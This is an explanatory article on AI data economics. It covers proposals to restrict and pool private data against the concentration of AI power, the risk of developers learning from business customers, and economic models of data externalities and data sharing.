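# Restricting and Pooling Private Data to Limit the Concentration of AI Power

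## Data as a source of power over AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Since about 2018, a number of economists, lawyers and computer scientists have argued that the suppliers of these examples could use AI's dependence on them to gain a say over it. Some of them now see this as a way to prevent control of AI from becoming concentrated. They propose that people and organisations limit who may obtain their private data, and that small groups pool such data for their own projects. Whether these limits would weaken the largest AI developers more than everyone else is an open question, and the answer depends first on what data contributes to a model.

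### What goes into a model

Computing power, data and algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns) determine how capable a model becomes. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report attributes recent progress to all three and estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Kasy (2025) adds expertise and energy to the list. Kasy argues that whoever controls these inputs also decides what objectives AI systems pursue.

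Researchers have measured how the inputs trade off. Kasy reproduces a formula that a Google DeepMind team fitted to language models in 2022:

L(N, D) = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average error when it predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and it rises with the computing budget. D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly, and a developer needs about twelve times as much text to halve the part of the error that comes from limited data. That part is added separately from the part that depends on model size, so even a developer that could afford a model of any size could not fully make up for missing data by spending more on computing, at least where the task is to predict text.

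Developers use data at several stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, by now more or less the whole public internet. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as answers written by specialists, to turn a general predictor into an assistant or fit it to one field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that score well. The scores may come from people who rate the answers, or from automatic checks on mathematics and programming problems with known solutions.

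Developers increasingly get their gains from work done after pre-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This shift can give holders of private data more power, because fine-tuning and human ratings require expert judgement, which the public internet records only patchily. It can also give them less, because automatic checks may need no private data at all. Kasy's extreme example is chess and Go, where programs with enough computing power generated vast numbers of training games by playing against themselves.

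### Private data and its peculiar economics

Private data is data that nobody has openly published. Some of it consists of personal records, such as a patient's mammogram, and some consists of company files, such as a manufacturer's sensor readings. The rest consists of usage traces that people leave when they use a service, such as the correction an office worker types after a chatbot gets a figure wrong. In July 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described such traces as "exhaust" from which models learn, and warned companies that they give AI developers know-how as well as money. Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells the kind of cloud environment Nadella recommends as the remedy.

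According to the legal scholar Solow-Niederman (2026), companies that want private data for AI mostly buy it from other businesses, in deals that bypass the individuals concerned, or ask users for broad consent through privacy policies and terms of service. Solow-Niederman concludes that this arrangement favours established companies. A firm with plenty of cash and a large user base can buy more data and collect more from its own users.

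Unlike most property, data can be both non-rival and excludable, in economists' terms. Many people can use it at once without using it up, but its holder can keep others from using it. For example, a hundred research groups could train AI on the same mammograms without making the scans less useful to anyone else. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, estimate that the world's hospitals and laboratories hold many billions of mammogram images, while the largest available datasets hold only 3 to 5 million. Hospitals don't share their scans because they have found no way to combine them without endangering patients' privacy.

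Data holders can exclude others from their data only until they give someone a copy. Every customer who buys a copy can then compete with the seller in selling or using the data. Trask and Strahm's 2025 essay, *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, gives this as the reason most people and firms, including the largest technology companies, do not sell the data they hold.

The non-rivalry of data also has limits. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) distinguishes data that takes elaborate analysis to interpret from information whose meaning is immediately clear, such as a password or a company's unreleased earnings. Immediately clear information mainly benefits whoever acts on it first. AI makes it much easier to extract such information from raw data, so holders may now have reason to guard a dataset they could once share with little loss.

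### Who controls the most capable systems

AI power is concentrated when a few companies, governments or people control the most capable AI systems and the gains from them. In December 2026 the leading developers, which train the most capable general models, are American companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47. In November the blogger thezvi observed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest setting and that the top models tie at a more moderate one.

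Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, run them and train them further. A small group that cannot afford to build a model from nothing can start from one of these, so it matters how far they trail the leading proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a common scale and finds the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, so the lag behind the leaders' in-house models is probably longer. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, whose makers face tighter American controls on chips and stronger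 defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

A leading developer may be only a few months ahead in capability, but capability is only part of its advantage. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) forecast a market in which a handful of developers serve millions of businesses and could learn from what those customers type and upload. Better models would attract more customers, who would supply more data, until the developers knew enough to compete with their own clients. The developers say that they do not train on business customers' inputs, and Dinneen and Vagle acknowledge that nobody outside knows whether any of them does. Their argument is firmer on the developers' incentives and on the wording of current contracts, which leaves it unclear whether the promise covers metadata and patterns of behaviour. Radsch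 (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, likewise attributes the advantage of dominant firms to layers of data from several markets and stages of development, rather than to any single dataset.

### How much data lies unused

Trask and Strahm argue that AI developers lack access to training data, not that the supply has run out, as some prominent figures in the industry believe. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "peak data" and Elon Musk on its exhaustion. The reported or estimated sizes of training sets are small. OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 78 terabytes and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used 180 terabytes, the most of any of the 952 models for which the research group Epoch AI had a figure. Trask and Strahm give a figure of a few hundred terabytes for leading models, which would fit on a few dozen shop-bought hard drives. They estimate that the world has digitised 180 to 200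 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio of digitised data to training data is nearer to a billion than to the million in their title.

Neither number measures how much data a model could learn from. The market research firm IDC forecast 175 zettabytes for 2025, close to Trask and Strahm's total, but its count covers all data that people and machines create, capture or copy. It is also a yearly flow, according to the description of IDC's 2025 forecast. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* reports that less than 2% of the new data of 2020 survived into 2021; the rest was temporary. The world's storage devices could hold only 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, as StorageNewsletter (2021) reported. If 2% of 180 zettabytes survived, the remaining 3.6 zettabytes would still be twenty million times the size of the largest known training set.

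Bytes can also be misleading because they measure storage space. A two-hour film may take up a thousand times as much space as a shelf of medical textbooks without holding a thousand times the knowledge. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a study of whether public text can keep up with the growth of language models, therefore counts tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. One token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. No one can confidently convert the world's zettabytes into tokens, since so much of the total is video, backup copies and machine logs.

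Trask and Strahm's argument about the quality of private data is stronger than their argument about its volume. Organisations keep checking their health records, transactions and supply-chain data because they depend on them, while few people check a web page this way. Even a small share of this data could be valuable in specialised applications, though its value varies by field because more complicated tasks require more data. Kasy argues that reliable prediction in genomics would take more observations than there are living people. The most useful data may not exist yet. Prewitt expects future devices, such as implants or minute-by-minute monitors of blood chemistry, to make today's holdings look sparse. The estimate therefore supports the modest claim that much useful data lies outside the leading developers' reach, most obviously in specialised fields, and that its holders can still choose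 where it goes.

### Why restriction and pooling need each other

Holders of private data can restrict access by withholding it from certain users, especially the leading AI developers, or by releasing it only for stated purposes. A small group of holders, such as the hospitals in one region, can also pool their data and train a model for their own use, perhaps through a data cooperative that they own and govern.

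Pooling data without restricting it would give the group little lasting advantage. Data is non-rival, so a leading developer that obtained the pool could combine it with its own data and far greater computing power, without having done the work of assembling it. Restriction without pooling would also fail. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) observe in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that one person who withholds data has effectively no bargaining power, since a few data points make no noticeable difference to a large model. Even if millions refused, their data would lie idle. In Scientific American's *Don’t Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, William Davidow and Michael Malone proposed putting AI on a "data diet", with a trusted custodian releasing personal data for single uses. They were content to let data lie idle because they wanted AI to intrude less on everyone, but such a diet would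 not help small groups catch up.

Prewitt combines restricting data with pooling it. Computing power tends to concentrate because it is largely a matter of money, but money cannot always buy new data. A group that keeps an unusual dataset closed and uses it to train an open-weight model might therefore match the leaders in its own field. Prewitt imagines a medium-sized country's public hospitals placing all their medical records under one accountable trustee, which builds a leading medical model and sells its discoveries abroad for the citizens' benefit.

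The example is a thought experiment, and Prewitt concedes two weaknesses in the strategy. Specialised data is unlikely to be essential to the best general models, so withholding it would not stop the leading developers from building them. Open-weight models might also fall further behind. On Raschka's figures, a group that starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro begins about three months behind the best public model. Its private data must therefore improve performance in the group's field more than those three months of general progress would, and this must remain true with each new release.

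Control over data can also help the leading developers. Trask and Strahm want owners to decide which of a model's predictions their data supports, and to earn money each time, so that they will share more of it with AI companies. The power to refuse could therefore leave the largest developers with less data or more, depending on the terms that owners accept.

### Origins of the idea

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that users of free online services are not paid for the data they supply. He developed the idea with four economists and engineers in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). The paper contrasted "data as capital", a by-product that companies collect for nothing, with "data as labor", a contribution that deserves a return. It suggested a data labour union that could strike by cutting off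 a platform's access to its members' data. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues were mainly concerned with income, productivity and dignity, and they doubted that a small company could succeed in this market without a technology giant as a partner. Davidow and Malone's data diet followed in 2020, along with a draft law for "data coalitions" from the RadicalxChange Foundation, the non-profit organisation that later published Prewitt's work. By 2021 the researchers Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li were using the term "data leverage" for the power that the public could draw from AI's dependence on data, in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you*. After the release of ChatGPT the emphasis moved from pay to control. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a national trust hold training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of revenue. *Collective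 Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) called for journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain through representatives. In 2026 large companies began to raise the issue on their own behalf. Nadella now urges businesses to draw a "trust boundary" around their data, usage traces and adapted models, as Fast Company Middle East reports, and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, accuses the leading developers of extracting their customers' know-how.

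## Proposals to restrict the release of private data

Nadella's trust boundary is the latest of four prominent proposals for restricting the release of private data. They differ in whose data they protect and what they forbid, and some would hardly affect the leading AI developers.

### Four ways to hold data back

William Davidow and Michael Malone proposed the data diet in Scientific American. Under it, an "information fiduciary", such as the credit bureau Equifax, would keep each person's records in the equivalent of a safe deposit box. The person would release only what a particular task required. A lender could use an applicant's salary and debts to decide on one loan, and Facebook could use someone's details only to provide its own service. A government agency would need a search warrant. Davidow and Malone preferred this to regulating AI systems directly, because the systems change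 so often that a remedy for one version may not work for the next. They expected AI to keep producing medical advances under the diet, but did not explain what data it would use.

In *We need to stop the data economy*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2020) proposes leaving personal data where it is but banning all trade in it, and points out that even the most capitalist societies refuse to put some things on sale, such as votes and organs. Véliz also wants a fiduciary duty that would oblige anyone who holds personal data to use it only in the interest of the person it describes, much as a doctor must put the patient first. This duty would bind every holder of data, whereas Davidow and Malone's fiduciary is a storage company that follows its customers' instructions. A similar duty in the University of Birmingham's *Reining in Big Tech* includes confidentiality, so a holder could not pass data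 to anyone not bound by the same duty. Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power* also proposes a ban on personalised content, according to the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*.

A ban on sales restricts data brokers, but it doesn't stop a company from training AI on records collected from its own users. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, wants to restrict this too. Its executive director, Amba Kak, asked Congress in October 2023 for a data minimisation law. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Kak argued that companies should face reasonable limits on the personal data they collect, use and keep, even if people have consented to more. Consent means little, for instance, when an employer installs software to monitor its workers' productivity. Kak also wanted limits on secondary use, which would stop a company from training AI on data it had gathered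 for another purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission had recently applied this principle to Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and used them to improve its Alexa assistant.

Kak's testimony also contains an argument against Davidow and Malone's custodian, though it does not mention them. Large stores of personal data attract thieves, and a single company that held everyone's records would attract them most. In later testimony to the Senate, which the AI Now Institute published, Kak noted that Meta and Google had changed their terms to allow AI training on user data. Meta notified users in Europe, where a law protected them, but not users in the United States, which had no such law.

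Unlike these three proposals, which protect individuals, Nadella's protects companies. It starts from a puzzle that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, so a seller who shows it to them risks giving it away for nothing. SN Scratchpad's *The Reverse Information Paradox*, the essay that Nadella published on 12 July 2026, describes a similar risk for the buyer. A company that pays to use an AI model must also reveal its own knowledge to get good work out of it. For example, a model drafts better contracts once someone has told it which clauses the company will never accept.

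Nadella proposes that each company keep its data, usage traces, adapted models and the private tests it uses to judge a model's work inside a "trust boundary", which nothing may cross without the company's consent. He also wants companies to be able to switch between models and to have the right to train their own models on the outputs they pay for. AI developers now restrict such training, although they trained their own models on the public internet.

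Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice beyond its cloud environment, because it sells products for each step Nadella recommends, as The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* observes. In June, Nadella agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that only Microsoft's own models allow the deepest customisation, and said that licensing them would raise the revenue of Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. OpenAI has been selling its models to the same companies that Microsoft wants as customers for its Copilot assistant, according to Fortune (2026).

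Microsoft's own conduct also falls short of the principle. Its subsidiary GitHub hosts software projects and sells a coding assistant, also called Copilot. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on the inputs, outputs and code of individual Copilot users unless they opted out, but would exempt business customers. The boundary also does not protect employees, whose corrections would become their employer's property. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* that companies will capture more and more of their workers' knowledge and use it to replace them, starting with the most junior.

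A company could therefore follow Nadella's advice and merely exchange one powerful supplier for another, although this does not refute his argument.

Three cases bring out how the proposals differ:

| Proposal | A fitness app sells its users' running records to an AI developer | An email provider trains a general model on its users' messages | A chatbot developer trains on a business customer's corrections |
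|---|---|---|---|
| Data diet | Only if each runner releases the records for that use | Only if each user releases the messages for that use | Covers only personal details in the corrections |
| Ban on trade, with a duty to users | Forbidden | Outside the ban; the duty permits it only if it serves the users | Covers only personal details in the corrections |
| Data minimisation and limits on reuse | Forbidden unless the app's purpose requires it | Forbidden, because training is a new purpose | Covers only personal details in the corrections |
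| Trust boundary | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden without the customer's consent |

### How a developer could replace its customers

Six weeks after Nadella's essay, Dinneen and Vagle described in detail how a developer could learn enough from its business customers to compete with them. They call this replacement through knowledge acquisition. The developer might learn from prompts, uploaded files, the model's answers or patterns in how employees work.

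Dinneen and Vagle distinguish four modes in which a developer may acquire the knowledge. It may do so overtly or covertly, and in either case it may use separate training runs or continual learning. Separate training runs require the developer to store the material. In continual learning, the model changes as people use it, and the developer does not need to store anything.

Suppose that a firm of employment lawyers uses a leading model to draft settlement letters. A partner raises the opening offer in one letter and strikes out an argument in another. A single correction reveals little, but several thousand of them, linked together, could show how the firm prices a claim and which arguments it gives up under pressure. The developer could obtain this knowledge in any of the four modes:

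- Overtly, from stored data: the firm lets the developer keep its drafts and train on them, perhaps in return for a specialised model.
- Overtly, through continual learning: the firm agrees to use a model that learns from its lawyers as they work, and the developer benefits from what the model has learnt.
- Covertly, from stored data: the developer keeps summaries of the drafts, which the contract may not count as the customer's content, and uses them in a later training run.
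- Covertly, through continual learning: the corrections change the developer's model directly, and no file of drafts remains for an auditor to find.

Customers who know about the arrangement may still have little choice, because a developer without close rivals could offer its best model only to firms that share their data. Dinneen and Vagle mention that Anthropic did not offer Fable 5, its leading model in August, to organisations that insisted on zero data retention. Anthropic said that it kept the data for safety work and did not train on it, but the case shows that the maker of a superior model can change the terms for keeping customers' data.

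The developer could then offer legal help directly to the firm's clients. AI developers have already begun to enter this market. In May 2026 Anthropic released 12 tools for practice areas that include employment law, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) described the company as aiming to be a major direct provider of legal technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic is also working with legal aid organisations to serve people without a lawyer, who make up about 80% of civil litigants by Anthropic's estimate. Some large law firms are helping to develop such products, including Freshfields, which has a partnership with Anthropic (Legal IT Insider, *Claude for Legal*).

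But a developer's move into the legal market does not show that it has learnt from its customers' work. Anthropic's tools combine sets of skills for its model with connections to other legal software, which a developer could build without looking at any firm's drafts. Damien Behan, the technology director of the law firm Brodies, told the Law Gazette that Anthropic's legal plugin seemed meant to show what its model could do rather than to compete in the legal market.

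Dinneen and Vagle admit that it is unclear whether any developer now replaces customers in this way. They think developers have an incentive to do so, because their high valuations require rapid growth and new markets, but they also give reasons why it may never happen. The law firm could run an open-weight model or use a private cloud. If several developers offered equally good models, none could force the firm to share its data. If customers caught a developer breaking its promises, its reputation would be seriously damaged. Contract and trade secret law would also give the firm a little more protection.

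The most interesting obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people use without being able to write it down. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that a developer may be unable to reconstruct it from what customers type. Nadella told Stratechery that tacit knowledge protects a company from its competitors, but according to the July essay, it leaks out through corrections. Both claims could be partly true for the employment lawyers. Corrections to letters could teach a model what a good offer looks like but would reveal much less about how a partner judges an opponent during negotiations. The threat is therefore greatest for firms that work mostly in text, and Dinneen and Vagle name software and law as the most vulnerable industries.

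They also accept that the benefits of replacement might outweigh the harm. A worker who could not afford a lawyer would gain from a cheap and competent substitute, even if it put a law firm out of business. The wider economy is in danger if the same few developers replace firms in one industry after another and nobody can then compete with them.

### The argument in three premises

The four proposals have different aims. Davidow, Malone and Véliz mainly want to protect people's freedom from companies and governments, while Nadella wants companies to keep the value that they create. In June Nadella had also warned of a future in which a handful of models capture all the economic returns, as The Indian Express' *Paying for intelligence twice* (2026) reports. As a remedy for concentrated AI power, all four depend on the same argument:

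1. Private data adds to an AI developer's capability, or to its hold over the people and firms that the data describes.
2. The gain grows with the capital and computing power of whoever exploits the data.
3. Restricting private data therefore costs the leading developers more than it costs everyone else.

Some direct evidence supports the first premise. GitHub found that programmers accepted its coding assistant's suggestions more often after it was trained on usage data from Microsoft's employees, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. There is also a small market in private workplace records. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes start-ups that sell their internal messages for AI training as they close down. One company that arranges such sales told Forbes that it had handled nearly 100 in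 a year and recovered over $1 million for the founders, as Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports. That is only about $10,000 per company, so buyers evidently find the archives useful but do not depend on any one of them.

The best objection is that a developer can usually find a substitute, as the low price suggests. If one law firm withholds its drafts, the developer can buy those of a bankrupt firm or pay lawyers to write examples. Prewitt replies that deeper and more unusual datasets are more likely to matter in their own fields, even if the best general models can do without them. The objection also does not apply to the premise's second half, because nothing can replace a person's own records for judging that person. For example, an insurer can learn little about whether a particular applicant has cancer from a million other people's scans.

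However, if the problem is companies' hold over people, lawmakers could forbid its misuse instead of restricting data. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* reports an argument for rules against specific harms, such as improper use of AI in hiring or lending. Kak responds in the same article that the industry may resist even flexible rules by warning that they would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Davidow and Malone's worry about constantly changing systems is a stronger reply, because a regulator would have to detect each misuse after the fact, while a company cannot misuse data it never obtained, however its software changes.

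Vincent and colleagues give the second premise its most explicit form. When information is public, they argue, it empowers everyone, but each actor's gain depends on a coefficient that represents the ability to exploit it. In the simplest version, an actor's gain is

G = c × V

where V is the value that the information could yield to someone able to exploit it fully, and c is the actor's coefficient. If a leading developer has a coefficient of 0.5 and a small group has one of 0.05, a published dataset worth 100 gives the developer 50 and the group 5. Publishing it helps both but widens the gap between them by 45. Vincent and colleagues think that the coefficient is "probably tightly coupled to capital". They do not measure it, and the numbers here only illustrate the idea.

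The language-model formula that Kasy reproduces raises a serious objection, because it implies that extra text helps most where text is scarce, whatever the size of the model. If one developer has one unit of text and another has ten, one more unit cuts the first developer's error by about thirteen times as much as the second's. Kak also observes that good data can let a small model outperform a larger one. Vincent and colleagues themselves expect AI to make it easier for all actors to extract value from public information, and they acknowledge that whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns was historically an open question.

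Their reply is that once everyone has extracted the same insight, the advantage passes to whoever has the money to act on it. If a hundred groups can find the same promising drug in a public dataset, most of the profit will go to a company that can pay for clinical trials. Computing power also matters more than the formula suggests when a dataset is very large, because a small group may not be able to afford to train on all of it. A small group may therefore improve its models more than a leader does with the same dataset and still earn less from it, so the second premise is more convincing about profits than about model quality.

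The third premise does not follow from the first two, because it depends on which data the leaders lose. Kak points out that the largest technology companies collect data from their own users, while others must largely rely on intermediaries. Google, for example, can draw on YouTube and potentially on Gmail and Google Drive. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that the current competition for data further entrenches such companies. A ban only on trading data would cut off a start-up that buys records from a broker but leave Google's own collection untouched, so it could make concentration worse.

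AI Now proposes restricting first-hand collection and reuse as well. Techdirt's *The American Privacy Rights Act's Hidden AI Ban* objects that the data minimisation rule in that American bill would in effect have stopped anyone from training multipurpose AI models on personal data. Such a rule would still favour small, specialised projects over the leading developers. A group of hospitals that wants a model to read mammograms can state its purpose in advance, but the maker of a general model can hardly say what its model will be for. However, the rule would not remove what existing models have learnt, and newcomers would have to manage without data that the leaders had used freely.

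The coefficient also shows why restricting everyone equally may achieve little. If the developer and the small group in the example both lose the dataset, the gap between them shrinks by 45, but the developer still gains ten times as much as the group from the remaining data. The group catches up only if it can keep using data that the developer cannot get. Vincent and colleagues therefore want trusted representatives to hold information and release it selectively, instead of leaving it public or with a single owner. They suggest that these representatives might share data under open licences that exclude only the market leaders, much as European law singles out very large platforms. Such licences would make the third premise true, provided that the leaders could not obtain the data from a licence holder.

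### Data, information and what to restrict

How much a holder loses by sharing a record also depends on whether the record is closer to data or to information, which Prewitt describes as two ends of a spectrum. Data takes analysis to interpret, while information is rivalrous because the benefit goes to whoever acts on it first. Most records contain some of both.

An unpublished earnings report is close to pure information. A trader who reads it the evening before publication can buy shares before the price rises. Another who reads it an hour later may find that the price has already moved, and after publication the figures give neither trader an advantage. The company can therefore protect almost all of the report's value by keeping it secret until a fixed date. By contrast, ten years of published reports from a thousand companies are data, which many analysts can study at once and draw different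 conclusions from without making them less useful to one another.

A hospital archive starts near the other end. Before a model can learn much from its scans, doctors must label them and connect them with what later happened to the patients. Several research groups could do this without interfering with each other, so secrecy would prevent useful research, unlike with the earnings report. But a single patient's record is information to an insurer deciding whether to cover that patient. AI also moves more of the archive towards the information end. If a model could search it in an afternoon and discover that patients on a certain drug have more strokes, the first investor to learn this could profit by betting against the manufacturer's shares.

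Davidow and Malone's rule of one release for one use works poorly in both cases. A trader can take nearly all of the earnings report's value by using it once. A developer might train on the archive only once, but the resulting model could serve any number of purposes for years. A hospital that wants to limit what others gain from its archive must therefore set terms not only for the records but also for who may use the trained model and for what.

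## The economics of sharing too much data or too little

A hospital that sets terms for the use of its archive affects many people who have no part in the decision. Economists disagree about whether such effects lead markets to share too much data or too little. Two prominent models, from 2020 and 2022, imply opposite answers and support different limits on private data.

### How one person's data reveals another's

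*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that people resemble one another, so one person's data also reveals something about others. An insurer that buys one man's genetic test results also learns something about his brother, who sold nothing. Economists call this effect on other people a data externality.

Suppose that an insurer wants to predict the future health costs of two brothers, Adam and Ben. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each of them, measured as a variance, is 1. The correlation between their costs is 0.8. If Adam's data reveals his costs exactly, the insurer's uncertainty about Ben falls from 1 to

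1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Ben can now protect only the remaining 0.36 by refusing to share. If many relatives with the same correlation also share their data, the uncertainty about Ben falls further, but only his own data can bring it below 0.2.

The externality also lowers the price of Ben's data. In the model, the insurer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each brother just enough to compensate for the extra privacy he loses by selling. Let v be the value each brother places on one unit of privacy. Ben would want v for his data if Adam doesn't sell, but only 0.36v if Adam does. The same is true of Adam, so the insurer can buy both brothers' data for 0.72v, which is less than the v it would pay for one brother's data alone.

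Acemoglu and colleagues assume that data describes people imperfectly, which makes the effect smaller. With the noise in their model, Adam's data reduces the uncertainty about Ben only to 0.68, and the price of Ben's data falls by 45% instead of 64%. Even so, low prices are poor evidence that people care little about privacy, since people may accept almost nothing for their data because others have already revealed most of what it contains.

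The same reasoning applies to firms that resemble one another, such as employment lawyers who price claims in similar ways.

However, the brothers could also end up better off. If Adam refuses the insurer's low offer, Ben would lose a full unit of privacy by selling, and the payment would cover only 0.36 of it, so he should refuse too. At that price, both selling and both refusing are stable outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the buyer can steer people towards selling. A representative who could assure each brother that the other would refuse might steer them towards refusing instead, which gives a theoretical reason to organise a data strike.

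### When closing a data market helps

Acemoglu and colleagues set the value of one unit of information to the buyer at 1. Selling data about a person therefore benefits society if their v is below 1 and harms it if their v is above 1. Without externalities, a market would sort people correctly, since only those with a v below 1 would sell.

With externalities, people may sell their data even when the total loss is large. If both brothers have a v of 2, the insurer gains information worth 2 and pays them 1.44 for it. The brothers lose privacy worth 4, so the sale leaves the three of them worse off by 2 in total. Closing the market would prevent this.

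The market works efficiently if the data of everyone with a v above 1 is unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise, closing it raises total welfare whenever

Σ (vᵢ − 1) × Lᵢ > Σ (1 − vⱼ) × Mⱼ

The left side adds up the harm to the people with a v above 1. Lᵢ is what the buyer learns about each of them from the data of people with a lower v, who always sell. The right side adds up the largest possible benefit from data about the people with a lower v. Mⱼ is what the buyer learns about each of them if everybody sells. If Adam's v is 0.5, the right side is 0.5 and the left side is 0.64 times the amount by which Ben's v exceeds 1. Closing the market therefore helps if Ben's v is above about 1.8. It may also help at lower values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

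When many people are involved, weak correlations between them can be enough to meet Acemoglu and colleagues' condition for closing the market. In their example, two communities have ten people each, and any two people in the same community have a correlation of 0.05. If each member's v is 0.9 in the first community and 3 in the second, the condition holds once the correlation between the communities exceeds about 0.11.

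Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A separate tax on each person's data could solve it but would be impractical. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that an intermediary transform Adam's data before the insurer sees it, so that it no longer reveals anything about Ben. Anonymising the data would hide Adam's identity but would not stop the insurer from learning about Ben.

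Having an intermediary remove the connections between people's data suits advertising or insurance better than AI training. A model can learn to read mammograms only because one patient's scans are informative about other patients, so removing every such connection would also remove what the developer wanted the model to learn.

The model may also overstate the benefits of selling data to AI developers. It counts all of the buyer's revenue as a gain to society, assuming that the buyer took none of it from other businesses. If a developer used its customers' knowledge to win over their clients, as Dinneen and Vagle fear, part of its revenue would otherwise have gone to those customers, and the case for closing the market would be stronger.

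### Why firms share too little

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the non-rivalry of data. In their main example, several companies develop self-driving cars. Every trip produces data, and a company can learn from its competitors' trips as well as its own. Each firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is the firm's labour, D is the data it can use, and η measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, so a firm that doubles its data produces about 4% more with the same workers. They chose this value from a guess that data accounts for about 5% of the economy. Studies of image recognition support the general shape of the formula, though not the exact number.

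The data that a firm can use is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm uses, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it can use, and N is the number of firms. The weight α, set at one half, determines how much a firm's own data counts compared with other firms' data. Because N multiplies only the second term, a larger economy gives a firm far more data if it can learn from all the others, but no more if it learns only from its own customers.

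Jones and Tonetti compare the best possible arrangement with three others. In the first, firms own the data their customers produce. They use all of it, whatever the customers would prefer, but sell little to other firms because a better-informed competitor might replace them. In the second, consumers own the data and can sell it to every firm. They don't mind if one company replaces another, so they sell widely, but firms' market power keeps the price of data too low, so they sell slightly less than would be best. In the third, the government protects privacy by outlawing data sales.

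| Arrangement | Share of its own data a firm uses | Share of other firms' data it can use | Welfare relative to the optimum | Yearly growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 56% | 56% | 1 | 0.79% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 0.995 | 0.79% |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 0.925 | 0.79% |
| Sales outlawed | 100% | 0% | 0.396 | 0.67% |

Welfare here includes both consumption and privacy. Jones and Tonetti assumed that sharing all of a person's data with every firm would hurt that person as much as losing 10% of their consumption. The score of 0.396 means that the ban leaves people as well off as they would be under the best arrangement if their consumption were cut to about 40% of its level there.

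These figures come from the 2019 working paper. The published article, Jones and Tonetti (2020), also concludes that firms hoard data and that consumer ownership is close to optimal. According to the American Economic Association (2020), firms in the published model sell competitors 25% of the data that consumers would sell, close to the 27% implied by the working paper. The welfare scores differ more between versions. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti give scores of 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343, with growth of 0.67% when firms share data and 0.50% when they cannot. The slides list the same settings as the working paper, but those settings would not produce these growth rates.

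Jones and Tonetti call the figures numerical examples and warn against treating them as "a formal calibration". In a talk, Tonetti described the model as a simple one "designed to illustrate basic forces". The ranking of the arrangements is more reliable than the scores. Jones and Tonetti varied how much people care about privacy and how much firms fear being replaced. With η at 0.06, firm ownership never beat consumer ownership by more than about 0.2%, while consumer ownership was better by 5.5% on average.

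The model's result for consumer ownership depends on the assumption that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm, perhaps because the law forbids exclusive contracts. If they could, each firm would pay them to keep their data from its competitors, and the outcome would be the same as under firm ownership. A leading AI developer can afford such exclusive deals more easily than a small group can. Giving people ownership of their data would therefore not spread it widely unless the law also restricted exclusive sales.

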